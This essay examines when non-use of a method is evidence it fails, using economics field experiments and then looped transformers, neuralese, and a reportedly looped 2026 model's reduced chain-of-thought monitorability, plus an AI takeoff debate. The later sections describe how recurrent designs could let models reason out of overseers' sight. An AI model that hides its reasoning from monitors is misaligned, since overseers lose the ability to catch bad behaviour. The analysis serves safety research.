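The experiment's estimate of a 20 percent saving has a standard error of 8 percentage points, however, so the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 36 percent. At the top of that range, the upgrades would have paid for themselves but still saved less than the software projected. A second comparison, between households that got the upgrades and applicants who did not, found a saving of only 8 to 10 percent, with a much smaller margin of error. That comparison was not randomized, but it makes a large saving less likely.

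Savings can also look small because people heat their homes more once heating is cheaper. Field staff measured indoor temperatures in almost 700 homes on cold days and found no clear difference between upgraded homes and others. Fowlie and colleagues value the extra warmth at less than $2 a year, even if the small difference the staff recorded was real.

The Department of Energy views the programme much more favourably. Its evaluation credits a typical upgrade with nearly $5,000 of benefits from reduced mortality, enough by itself to cover the cost. Fowlie and colleagues reject this figure. It depends on a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot, and on assumptions that convert the answers into deaths. They add that the department left out the harm from higher levels of radon and formaldehyde in upgraded homes. Their results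 come from low-income households in one state, but they cite a study of a Wisconsin programme, also open to better-off households, in which measured gas savings were 29 percent of those projected.

The negative return applies to people who would have to pay for the work. The Michigan households would have paid nothing and saved about $233 a year. In a companion paper, *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?* (2015), Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram report that they told households through several channels that the work was free and the benefits sizeable, but most still did not take part.

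Hassle is one possible reason. Applicants needed utility bills, proof of earnings, the deeds to the home and a social security card for everyone living there. The wait could exceed a year, and only about 40 percent of applications in the campaign group ended in an upgrade. If an upgrade's lifetime savings are worth about $2,350 in today's money, an application was worth roughly $940 on average, before counting the time and the disruption of building work. Some people could sensibly decide not to apply. Others may have doubted the promised savings, and the experiment cannot separate the two reasons.

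An observer who suspects a hidden obstacle can list the steps between wanting a method and having it, but a better check is to remove the obstacle for some people and see whether they adopt. In Michigan, recruitment and help with the paperwork raised participation by 5 percentage points, so lack of information or hassle stopped some households, but most stayed out even with help. If a hidden obstacle explains non-use, the gain people expect is smaller than the effort of overcoming it. Someone who won't spend three days on an application evidently expects the upgrade to be worth less than three days of her time, though it may still work as the builders describe.

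### Not knowing what a method is worth

People can also turn down a real gain because they don't know about it. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) studied large textile firms in India, many of which lacked management practices that were standard elsewhere and seemed cheap to introduce. The economists randomly chose some plants to receive free advice from a large international consulting firm and compared them with plants that did not. According to a policy brief on the project, *Does management matter?* (Bloom, 2011), the consultants first examined how each plant was run and then spent four months helping to introduce the new practices.

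Productivity in the plants that adopted the practices rose by 17 percent in the first year. Quality and efficiency also improved, and the plants held less stock. Within three years the firms had opened more plants, which suggests that the gain was more than a brief response to the consultants' presence. The sample was only 17 firms, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, so the 17 percent figure is less certain than the finding that the practices helped.

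Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. According to *Does Management Matter?*, NBER's digest of the research, firms often had not heard of the practices or did not appreciate how they could improve performance. Only an owner who knew of a practice had judged it, and his judgement is weak evidence if he had never seen it tried in a plant like his own.

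By the efficiency argument, even if many owners are ignorant, a few should find the better method, undercut the rest and drive them out of business. This had not happened in the Indian textile industry. Bloom and colleagues think that limits on managers' time kept the better-run firms from expanding enough to displace the others. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) also point to obstacles that kept new firms from entering and existing ones from growing. An observer can therefore check whether a firm that used the method could take customers from firms that did not. If it could, and years have passed, ignorance is a poor explanation for why firms still don't use the method.

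It also helps to ask potential users what gain they expect, and to compare their answers with measured results. Outside experts thought people in both Michigan and India were passing up an easy gain, but the experts were right only about India. An observer could have seen beforehand that the management practices recommended in India were already widely used elsewhere. The case for insulation in Michigan came largely from engineering software that few people had checked against energy bills. Many evaluations of energy programmes also came from organisations with a stake in the result, such as utilities that regulators could penalise if the promised savings did not appear.

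### When one person gains and another pays

Employees may withhold information from owners because they would lose by sharing it. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) report this problem among football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan.

A standard football has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. Workers cut them from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die, which works like a pastry cutter. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, don't fit together without gaps, and even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 percent of each sheet when cutting them. The economists paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement for the industry, but he found none. Then one of the economists happened to watch an online video of a Chinese factory that arranged its pentagons differently. He and an architect designed a die for hand cutting that produced about 272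 pentagons per sheet instead of about 250. The economists later learned that mathematicians had published the same arrangement in 1990 and that it appeared in Wikipedia's article on pentagons.

This was close to a real banknote on the pavement. At a typical firm the new die would cut total costs by a little under 1 percent, in an industry where profits are about 8 percent. All the costs of switching came to about $208 per cutter, which the typical firm would recover in 43 days. (Two of the largest firms never let the economists see their production, and may already have known the arrangement.)

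In May 2012 the economists gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, with a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration. They expected firms to adopt it quickly and planned to study how it spread to others. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One firm outside the group, among the largest in the city, had also adopted it. That firm eventually bought 40 of the dies and used them for all its production, which strongly suggests that they saved money.

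When the economists asked owners why they weren't using the die, 10 of the 18 who answered said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling. More than 90 percent of firms paid cutters by the piece, with no reward for saving material, and the new die slowed them down at first. The economists made the deliberately cautious assumption that cutting pentagons would take twice as long. Pentagons take up about a third of a cutter's time, so his hourly earnings would fall by a quarter. In later tests the new die took only 27 percent longer per sheet, but cutters could not have known this in advance. Because cutters' wages are less than 1 percent of costs, a typical firm could have paid for all the extra time, even at the cautious estimate, and kept more than four fifths of the saving. The large firm that adopted the die on its own paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus.

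Some cutters misled their employers. One told the research team privately that he could get 10 to 12 extra pieces from a sheet, then told the owner he could get only two to four. The owner asked to watch him cut a sheet, and the cutter produced 275 pentagons. The firm then adopted the die.

In September 2013 the economists ran a second experiment with the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. They reminded all the owners about the die. At a randomly chosen half of the firms, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, roughly a month's income, for showing the owner that they could use the die well. Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 that got the offer had adopted it, and none of the other 13 had. If the offer had made no difference, the chance that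 all five adopters would be in the group that got it was about 2 percent.

The payment was less than the typical firm would save in a month, so owners could probably have afforded the change without it. But the firms with the offer also got an explanation of the problem, practice material and a demonstration by their own worker, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Eight of the 13 firms still did not adopt, so the way firms paid their workers is probably not the whole explanation.

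Atkin and colleagues explain why owners listened to cutters who had a reason to mislead them. In their model, a new tool can be slower and save nothing, slower but save material, or faster. A cutter on piece rates wants only the faster tool, and calls the other two bad. Suppose the owner gives the three types probabilities of 60, 10 and 30 percent. If the cutter calls a tool bad, it isn't the faster type, and the chance that it saves material is 10 in 70, or about 14 percent. Rejecting it can then be the owner's best choice, because the cutter's advice usually serves the owner too. The owner could pay cutters more for using tools that save material, but changing the pay system is costly, and such tools may be too rare to justify it.

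An outsider can learn very little from the owner's decision in this model. The owner rejects a slow tool whether or not it saves material, so his rejection is equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio of 1). It shows only that the tool isn't faster, which was never in dispute. To detect a split of this kind, an observer can ask who would do the extra work, how they are paid, and whether the person making the decision depends on them for information. The observer can then look for firms with a different arrangement. If firms whose workers share the gain adopt the method and the others don't, the others' non-use is weak evidence against the method.

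Amit Khandelwal, one of the economists, argues in a Columbia Business School article that the problem is common outside Pakistan too, and that workers may need to share the benefits of a new technology before they will tell the owner the truth about it. Atkin and colleagues point out that the same problem may explain some of the ignorance in the Indian textile firms. Competition did not solve the problem quickly in Sialkot, although the firms there sold nearly all their output in export markets that seemed quite competitive.

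### Good on average, bad for some

The three experiments were mainly about the average gain. An average can be misleading, because a method can be very good for some people and useless for others. Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, makes this argument about hybrid maize in Kenya, where trials at research stations had shown that improved seed and fertiliser could raise maize yields and profits by 40 to 100 percent. Yet many farmers did not use hybrid seed, and overall use was not rising.

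Ignorance is an unlikely explanation here. About 90 percent of the households in Suri's data had used hybrid seed at some point, and they had first used it 19 years earlier on average. At least 30 percent started or stopped using it between one survey and the next. These farmers had much more experience with the seed than most Indian textile firms had with the management practices.

Suri did not run an experiment. She used repeated surveys of the same households between 1996 and 2004 to estimate how much each kind of farmer gained. In simplified form, her model is:

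expected gain for a farmer = *B* + *φθ*

*B* is the average gain, and *θ* measures how well the farmer does with one kind of seed relative to the other. The number *φ* converts this relative advantage into a difference in yield. A farmer who is equally good with both seeds has a *θ* of zero, even if her harvests are far larger than her neighbours'.

The average gain in yield from hybrid seed was about 60 percent, before counting the cost of getting the seed. For many farmers the gain was close to zero or negative, and for a small group it was about 150 percent. The farmers in that small group did not use hybrid seed. They tended to live far from suppliers of seed and fertiliser, so Suri concludes that the cost of access used up much of their gain. Farmers with a somewhat smaller gain and easier access used the seed every year, while those with almost no net gain used it in some years and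 not others. If this is right, nearly all the farmers chose sensibly, including those who passed up the largest increase in yield.

The estimates depend heavily on the method, though. Standard statistical techniques applied to the same data put the average gain anywhere from about zero to 200 percent. *Revisiting Correlated Random Coefficient Model in Technology Adoption* (Suzuki, 2024) challenges an assumption in Suri's method, that a farmer's choice of seed does not depend on how productive she is in general. Suppose hybrid seed raises yields by 20 percent and costs $60 more to grow. Switching adds $100 to a $500 harvest, which covers the extra cost, but only $40 to a $200 harvest, which does not. The more productive farmer therefore chooses the hybrid even though the percentage gain is the same on both farms.

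Suzuki generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which farmers behaved like this and applied the method to them. It gave correct results for farmers who had switched, because their harvests with the two seeds could be compared directly, but badly wrong results for farmers who always or never used the hybrid. Suri's most striking result, the 150 percent gain, is an estimate for farmers who never used the hybrid, so it is among the least secure. Suzuki's simulations do not show how wrong it is, because that depends on the real costs and yields. The evidence that many farmers had tried the hybrid and gone back and forth does not depend on the method.

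Most of these farmers used fertiliser together with hybrid seed or not at all, and those who used none were not necessarily making the best choice for their land. Suri cites experiments in western Kenya by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, who found that fertiliser was very profitable on average. When they offered farmers a way to commit to buying it at harvest time, rather than at planting, use rose by 17 percent, about as much as from halving the price. This suggests that some non-users would have gained from fertiliser but had trouble setting money aside for it.

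An observer can test whether differences between users explain non-use by checking whether adoption varies with something that affects the gain or the cost, such as soil or distance from a supplier. People who tried a method and gave it up, like the New Mexico growers who abandoned hybrid corn, are especially informative. If adoption does vary this way, a farmer's decision is good evidence about her own farm but poor evidence about other farms. Projected benefits call for the same caution, because a good average result does not show that the remaining non-users would gain.

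Differences between users explain partial use of a method better than they explain complete non-use. Suppose each firm has a one-in-twenty chance of gaining from the method, independently of the others. Among ten firms, the chance that none would gain is 60 percent, so it would be no surprise if none of them used it. Among a hundred firms, the chance is 0.6 percent.

The calculation fails if the users share an obstacle, as nearly all of Sialkot's 135 firms did by paying their cutters by the piece.

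## Whether outsiders would know: the case of looped transformers

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 post by Rauno Arike of the research group Aether, gives six arguments for expecting frontier developers to switch soon to neuralese and seven against. Neuralese is reasoning that never passes through readable text. One of the seven arguments is that people had put a lot of work into neuralese models and none worked at scale, which suggested that they were hard to build. About a year later, a news report said that OpenAI had used a related but less extreme design in its new model, Astra.

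Arike relied on more than non-use. Researchers had known for 30 years that training tends to become unstable when a network feeds its output back into itself many times, which is called recurrence. He reasoned that if there were an easy remedy, someone would have found it. Small changes that added recurrence to the transformer had also given disappointing results, so he expected that success would take a drastically different design. Recurrence can also slow training. A transformer can learn from all the tokens in a training text at once, but a model loses this advantage if each token's calculation has to wait for the final result of the one before.

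The main argument on the other side was that text carries very little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, roughly as much as one of the thousands of numbers in a model's internal state. Arike also noted that developers were spending a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning, where recurrence is less of a disadvantage. He did not reach a confident view.

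### A leak and a partial reply

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", another name for a looped transformer. Such a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Safety researchers were alarmed because they rely on reading models' reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

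Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its model from 2023. Depth is the number of calculations that must happen in sequence before the model writes a token. He did not say whether Astra used loops, and when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him back to the statement. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the design to keep the model's reasoning legible.

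Outsiders still could not be sure that Astra used loops. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thought it highly likely, but noted that Pachocki's statement would also be true of an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers. Three months later, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

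### How the loop works

An ordinary transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, the token's internal state. Each layer updates this state in two steps. The first, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second processes the result. The model uses the state after the last layer to choose the next token.

Raschka explains the looped version with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. The model runs each token's state through its 22 layers from first to last, then through all of them again before choosing the next token. Each token therefore gets 44 layers' worth of calculation from 22 layers' worth of parameters.

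This saves memory for parameters but very little else. The model does about as much calculation as one with 44 different layers, and it stores separate attention data (the KV cache) for each pass. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set of data between the two passes, which halved the storage but made the model worse. A third pass brought a small improvement that was not worth the extra computing.

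A looped transformer runs its internal state through the same layers several times before writing each token. Later tokens can read the stored states of earlier ones, as in any transformer, but each layer can use only what the layers before it have produced. The longest chain of calculation that never passes through text therefore cannot exceed the number of layers times the number of passes. In full neuralese, a fully recurrent model feeds the final state for one token into the start of the next, so the hidden chain can grow for as long as the model keeps writing.

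Arike counts a model as neuralese only if it can carry out more than 10,000 major operations in a row without going through text. A large open model with 94 layers does about 470, or five per layer. His later post, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), cites an estimate of about 400 for GPT-3. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, but if it was similar to GPT-3's, Astra would do at most about 800, less than a tenth of Arike's threshold.

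### From Universal Transformers to Loopie

The idea was old by the time OpenAI reportedly used it. The Universal Transformer of 2018 applied a single layer repeatedly and could learn to stop earlier for some tokens than for others. Huginn, a 2025 model with 3.5 billion parameters, looped a block of four layers, with two ordinary layers before it and two after. Its developers varied the number of loops during training so that users could later choose any number up to 64. On a test of common sense, the benefit of extra loops levelled off after about eight, but more loops continued to improve results in mathematics and programming.

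Ouro, which ByteDance published in the same year, ran its whole stack of layers four times. The version with 2.6 billion parameters had 48 layers, so each token went through 192 layer passes. Huginn and Ouro could match much larger ordinary models on reasoning tests, but those comparisons did not account for the extra computation. A model that runs every layer four times does roughly four times as much computation per token as an ordinary model of the same size, and its developers could have used that computation for more layers instead. Huginn and Ouro therefore showed that looping could work, but not that it was a better use of computation than adding layers.

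In July 2026 Gao and colleagues presented Loopie, a looped transformer, in versions with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. It did better than ordinary models that took the same time to train, and it worked best with two loops. So as looped models grew larger, their developers went from dozens of loops to four and then to two.

### What one more pass is worth

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, April 2026) is the most careful measurement of the disadvantage of looping. It compared models that all put each token through 20 layers. The ordinary model had 20 different layers. The looped models had two unshared layers at each end and a shared block between them, which was eight layers run twice, four layers run four times, or two layers run eight times. At the same width, all the models needed about the same computation per token, but those that looped more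 had fewer parameters.

The team carried out 116 training runs at six compute budgets and fitted one formula to all of them:

loss = *E* + *A*(*N*₁ + *r*^*φ* × *N*₂)^(−*α*) + *B* × *D*^(−*β*)

*N*₁ is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, *N*₂ the number in the shared block, *r* the number of passes and *D* the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, and *φ* measures how much the repeated passes help. If *φ* were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the repeats would add nothing. The best estimate was 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

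The table shows how many different blocks a repeated block is worth under this formula. The last column uses the higher exponent of 0.65 that the team reached by improving the design.

| Passes through the block (and cost in blocks) | Worth, with exponent 0.46 | Worth, with exponent 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

With four passes, a looped model of 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one of 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one of 1 billion. The looped model trailed the ordinary one by about as much in a pair of runs with about 20 times the compute of the largest in the main set.

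The improved design used hyperconnections, which carry information between passes along several parallel paths instead of one. With two passes, it matched or beat the ordinary model at some computing budgets, but the ordinary model did not get hyperconnections, which might have helped it too. Developers of looped models, including Huginn's, often save computing by sending the training signal back through only the last few passes. In Schwethelm and colleagues' runs, this shortcut lowered the loss because the saved computing allowed training on more text, but it also reduced the exponent to 0.38, meaning that each pass had become less useful.

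These results are about predicting text, which may understate how capable looped models are. Saunshi and colleagues found earlier that, at equal compute, looped models predict text less well but do disproportionately well on reasoning tasks. Schwethelm's models were too small to show consistent differences in reasoning.

A few months later, researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance got the opposite result in *SMELT* (2026). They point out that the earlier comparison kept the amount of calculation equal but gave looped models fewer parameters, so looping might have lost only because those models had less room to store knowledge. They therefore kept the total number of parameters and the size of the KV cache nearly equal, as well as the amount of calculation.

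They could do this because they used mixture-of-experts models. Each token uses only a few experts, so adding more increases the number of parameters but adds hardly any calculation. In one example, the ordinary model had 12 layers with 192 experts each, and the looped version ran the middle six layers twice. To offset the extra calculation, the researchers made the looped model's layers narrower, cutting the internal state from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. They then raised the number of experts to 288 to restore the lost parameters. The looped model ended up with 2.9 percent more calculation per token than the ordinary model and 0.4 percent more parameters.

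The looped models did better at every size, up to 54 billion parameters. To reach the same loss, they needed 6.8 to 10.0 percent less training compute at one budget and 14.7 to 18.0 percent less at ten times that budget. In 83 of 96 matched pairs, the looped model also scored higher on a broad set of language tests. Two passes again beat three or four, because each extra pass required a narrower model.

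Looping thus worked better with mixture-of-experts layers than it had in the dense models. It isn't clear exactly how these layers help. Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit to a token being able to go to different experts on its second pass, but in the SMELT models tokens went to many of the same experts on both passes.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power looping would save in a frontier model. *SMELT* extrapolated to a budget about five times larger than that of its biggest runs and got savings of 20 to 24 percent, but the margin of error included zero for two of its three groups of models. The matched tests do not support Kahn's report that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Kahn may have confused computing power with the number of stored parameters, which looping can cut by half or more.

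### Passing hidden states from one token to the next

Designs closer to full neuralese have had more mixed results. In 2024 Hao and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary transformer to feed internal states back into itself in place of some of its written reasoning. They added recurrence only after the main training run, so that run stayed fast. But Arike noted that the test scores were not very good, and nobody had built a large version by the time he wrote.

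Raschka describes a more recent attempt, the "full-bandwidth transformer" of August 2026. It still writes out every token, but it also mixes the final internal state from the previous token into the start of the computation for the next one. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this shortened the written reasoning on competition mathematics, while accuracy stayed the same or rose. Supporters of neuralese would predict roughly this result.

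But the reasoning was no longer shorter once the researchers had trained the model to follow instructions, as developers do with nearly every model they release. The researchers also didn't check whether adding a few ordinary layers would have shortened the reasoning just as much. A frontier developer reading this in August 2026 would have had good reason to run a larger test, but little reason to build its next model this way.

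### How well the argument did

Arike claimed that the absence of neuralese models showed they were hard to build. The later tests mostly support him. In the standard recipe of early 2026, a looped block's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, so a frontier developer would have been right to leave it out of a dense model. Recurrence across tokens had still not clearly succeeded, even in small models.

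If the report about Astra is right, it would have been wrong to predict from this argument that looping would stay unused. Non-use can show that a technique isn't yet worth using, but it doesn't show how close it is, and looping turned out to be close. A block run twice takes as much compute as two separate blocks, but performs like 1.4 of them in the basic recipe and 1.6 with hyperconnections. In mixture-of-experts models, the looped version does better. Outsiders in 2025 could not tell a technique that needed one or two improvements from one that needed a dozen, because developers used neither.

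Arike's inference that success would take a drastically different design also looks weaker now, because running some layers twice is a small change to a transformer. Astra does not refute him, since he was writing about neuralese, which needs far more hidden steps than a few loops provide. But it would have been wrong to conclude that small recurrent changes were a dead end, because one of them turned out to matter commercially.

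OpenAI reportedly adopted a milder version of the technique that people had doubted. This probably happens often, because a broad idea has many variants and only one has to work. Suppose five variants each have an independent 10 percent chance of reaching a frontier model within a year. The chance that at least one does is 41 percent. Someone who judges the prospects of "recurrence" by the failure of its most ambitious form will therefore underestimate them.

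In his reassessment, Arike asks why the change came only in 2026, although researchers had studied looped transformers for years. He suggests, among other explanations, that reinforcement learning now takes up enough of total compute to make recurrent designs worthwhile. This explanation fits full neuralese better than looped transformers. A looped transformer can still learn from all the tokens of a text at once, so it never had the disadvantage that reinforcement learning would reduce. The spread of mixture-of-experts models and a better choice of which layers to loop seem more likely reasons, although OpenAI has not said whether either applies to Astra.

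Developers may also have held back because they valued readable reasoning, which Arike had listed among his arguments against a switch. The Information reports that OpenAI limited the technique in Astra for this reason. That may be true, but the published experiments suggest that a company interested only in cost would also choose a small number of loops. Arike guesses that Astra uses three or four, and an outsider can't tell from such a number whether OpenAI wanted to keep the reasoning readable or to save money.

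### Whether looping hides the reasoning

Raschka doubts that loops do much to hide a model's reasoning. A looped model still writes out a chain of thought but does more calculation before each token, as any larger model does. OpenAI had been hiding most of its models' reasoning from customers since o1 in 2024, so only the company itself could lose much insight into the reasoning if it adopted loops. Astra uses fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy, but Raschka thinks this may simply mean that it makes fewer mistakes. He compares Sol with its smaller sibling, Luna, which needs 80 percent more tokens for similar results, though few people would say this makes Sol much harder to interpret.

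He acknowledges that OpenAI's documentation for Astra reports that its reasoning is somewhat less monitorable than Sol's, meaning that an observer is less able to tell from the text what the model is doing. The difference is mostly found where the reasoning is shorter and less informative. He points out that this difference doesn't show that loops are the cause.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at several factors that might affect how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. The researchers measured this indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how far it can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Models that were better at predicting text after their main training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some design changes improved it further. Reinforcement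 learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

These findings support part of Raschka's view. Loops are at most one cause among several, and a company that gave them up would still face the others. But the findings also count against any claim that design makes no difference. draganover, who collected evidence on the same question, similarly concludes that better text prediction reliably improves unwritten reasoning and that changes such as looping can add to it.

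Pachocki's factor of two is also less reassuring than it sounds. Arike cites experiments in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could handle tasks twice as long, measured by the time a person needs, without writing out their reasoning. If that relationship held, doubling the depth would let models handle tasks about six times as long. Arike is not very confident in the 1.3 figure, and he expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving makes a related objection. Specialists in the theory of computation told him that a limit on depth is useful only when it is very low, so a model that wrote a token after hundreds of passes would be only nominally safe.

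Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, asked whether OpenAI could easily raise the number of loops in a finished model. With Huginn, whoever runs the model can choose a higher number. Published tests give some reason to doubt that large numbers would be worth the extra compute, since two passes beat three or four wherever researchers held compute fixed. But those tests compared models trained for a given number of passes, and no one has published such a test at Astra's scale.

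### How much outsiders miss

Without the leak, outsiders would probably have learned about Astra's design later, or not at all. Pachocki said OpenAI would share more details in the future, but he said so only after The Information had published its story. The model's behaviour would not have revealed the design, because shorter reasoning has several other explanations. A reader of Arike's reassessment recalled similar speculation in the spring about Anthropic's model Mythos, and asked whether anyone had since confirmed or refuted it.

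If the report is right, OpenAI must have chosen the design well before September, since a frontier model takes months to train and test. It may already have been training Astra in April, when the best public evidence indicated that looped models perform worse at equal compute. An outsider who read that evidence and saw no looped frontier model would have had two apparently independent reasons to doubt looping, but the second would have been mistaken.

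Training models to reason through reinforcement learning is an earlier example. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that an internal OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first convincing results in mid-2023. The company already expected the method to scale, but outsiders saw no product built on it until OpenAI released o1 about fourteen months later.

This delay gives a rough idea of how much outsiders miss. If a developer adopts six important methods a year and each stays hidden for fourteen months on average, outsiders don't know about roughly seven of the methods it is using at any time. If disclosure is equally likely in every month, a method has a 65 percent chance of still being secret after six months of use, 42 percent after a year and 8 percent after three years. Apparent non-use is therefore very weak evidence that a method only a few months old fails.

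The fourteen-month figure comes from a single case, probably an unusually open one. OpenAI had a strong reason to announce o1, because customers could see the reasoning model's better answers and would pay for them. A method that only makes training cheaper gives a company nothing to advertise. Any list of secrets that became public is also biased, because it omits those that are still hidden.

A broader measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies. The index covers many subjects besides training methods, so it gives only a crude estimate of the chance that outsiders would know about a particular method.

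Suppose outsiders would nonetheless have a 40 percent chance of learning that the technique was in use, and that each of the other three links between working and visible use has an 80 percent chance of holding. Seeing no use would then lower a 30 percent prior that the technique works to about 26 percent. If outsiders could see everything, it would fall to 18 percent, so secrecy removes about two thirds of the evidence that non-use would otherwise provide.

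Reporting rules may not help the public much. In 2025 Pachocki and researchers from several companies signed a paper asking developers to assess how monitorable their models are and to publish the results. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) says that under a European code of practice, developers report these assessments to the European Union's AI Office. A regulator could then know that a developer had adopted a new design while everyone else still treated the design's apparent absence as evidence that it fails.

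Outsiders can see much more of what open developers do. Anyone can inspect the structure of a model whose parameters are public, which made the spread of the optimizer Muon easy to follow. Open developers face many of the same costs as secretive ones, so their choices are a useful guide to what is worth doing. They also gave some warning of looping. ByteDance had published Ouro in 2025, and anyone could download Nanbeige's looped model about two months before the story about Astra.

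## Dangerous capabilities that nobody is seen using

Wrongly dismissing a dangerous capability can leave people unprepared for serious harm, whereas a developer who wrongly dismisses an optimizer trains its models a little more slowly. Some people use the efficiency argument to claim that no undiscovered method could suddenly make AI far more powerful, because someone would have found it by now. Others use it to claim that a known way of attacking computer systems is no threat, because attackers don't use it.

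### What companies would spend

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has set out a version of the first argument based on corporate spending on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. If AGI were close, the argument goes, big corporations would be spending far more to get there first, perhaps half of their research budgets. They weren't, so either AGI was not close or they were all failing to see it coming, which seemed unlikely. He asked readers for examples of whole industries that had neglected a technology vital to their profits. If nobody could find any, that would support the argument.

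His own candidate was the drug industry. DeepMind's program AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, had beaten the academic groups working on the problem. A blog post that Kokotajlo quotes was harsher about companies such as Novartis and Pfizer, for letting an outsider with almost no background in molecular science overtake them on a problem that mattered far more to them than to DeepMind's parent company. The post compares this to a drug company winning the ImageNet contest while technology companies barely noticed. For some protein families, certain drug companies had private collections of structures as large as the public one, so a lack of interest in proteins doesn't explain why they fell behind.

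The example shows that the companies with the most to gain from a method can fail to look for it. It is weaker evidence that a valuable method can stay undiscovered, because DeepMind did find this one. The efficiency argument holds if even one party takes up the method, and that party may come from another industry.

One reader objected that nothing makes companies good at forecasting AGI. Unlike a trader who is right about share prices, someone who predicts AGI better than others doesn't gain more influence over what large corporations do. The reader also asked why, if companies were such good forecasters, they didn't take the danger of human extinction from AI seriously. Kokotajlo replied that companies are generally good at pursuing their own interests and could hire the necessary experts, but added that he gave the argument little weight. He had also suggested that a well-informed company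 might hold back because it didn't want to stake so much on a possibility, or because it expected a government to nationalise the technology or rivals to copy it.

The low spending did not last. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, calls the AI boom the most expensive ever. If low spending was evidence that AGI was far away, high spending is evidence that it is closer. Neither is strong evidence, since companies also spend because their current products sell or because their rivals are spending.

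### Whether crude versions come first

Christiano's own argument requires only that companies notice a profit, not that they forecast anything. In the 2018 essay that the debate was about, he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that would transform it, and would have made enormous profits in the meantime. Competition should therefore bring crude versions of any valuable method into use first, and outsiders should see AI becoming steadily more useful. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

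*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the disagreement to 2008, when Yudkowsky argued with Robin Hanson. Hanson expected an AI revolution as gradual as the Agricultural Revolution, with each invention building on the last.

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful technology has forerunners, but he doesn't accept that a forerunner with 95 percent of the ingredients must have even 10 percent of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was almost able to, yet it produced very little power. Whether a chain reaction sustains itself depends on how many further neutrons each neutron leads to on average. If the average is 0.999, the number of neutrons falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value after 10,000 generations, but if it is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold.

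His other examples are less clear-cut. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. A year before Bitcoin, no currency had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained few new ideas but broke the trend in how well computers played. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have not come close to reaching the Moon.

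Christiano replied that jumps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers. A single project may improve suddenly when it learns a trick it was missing, but the leading projects have already made the easy improvements, so it is hard to get far ahead of the best existing system. He expected that by the time AGI is near, a newcomer would face an industry that had invested trillions of dollars. He conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. His argument is therefore strongest for methods that many well-funded groups are already pursuing. Looped transformers fit the pattern he expects, since a mild form reportedly reached a frontier model while full neuralese remained unproven.

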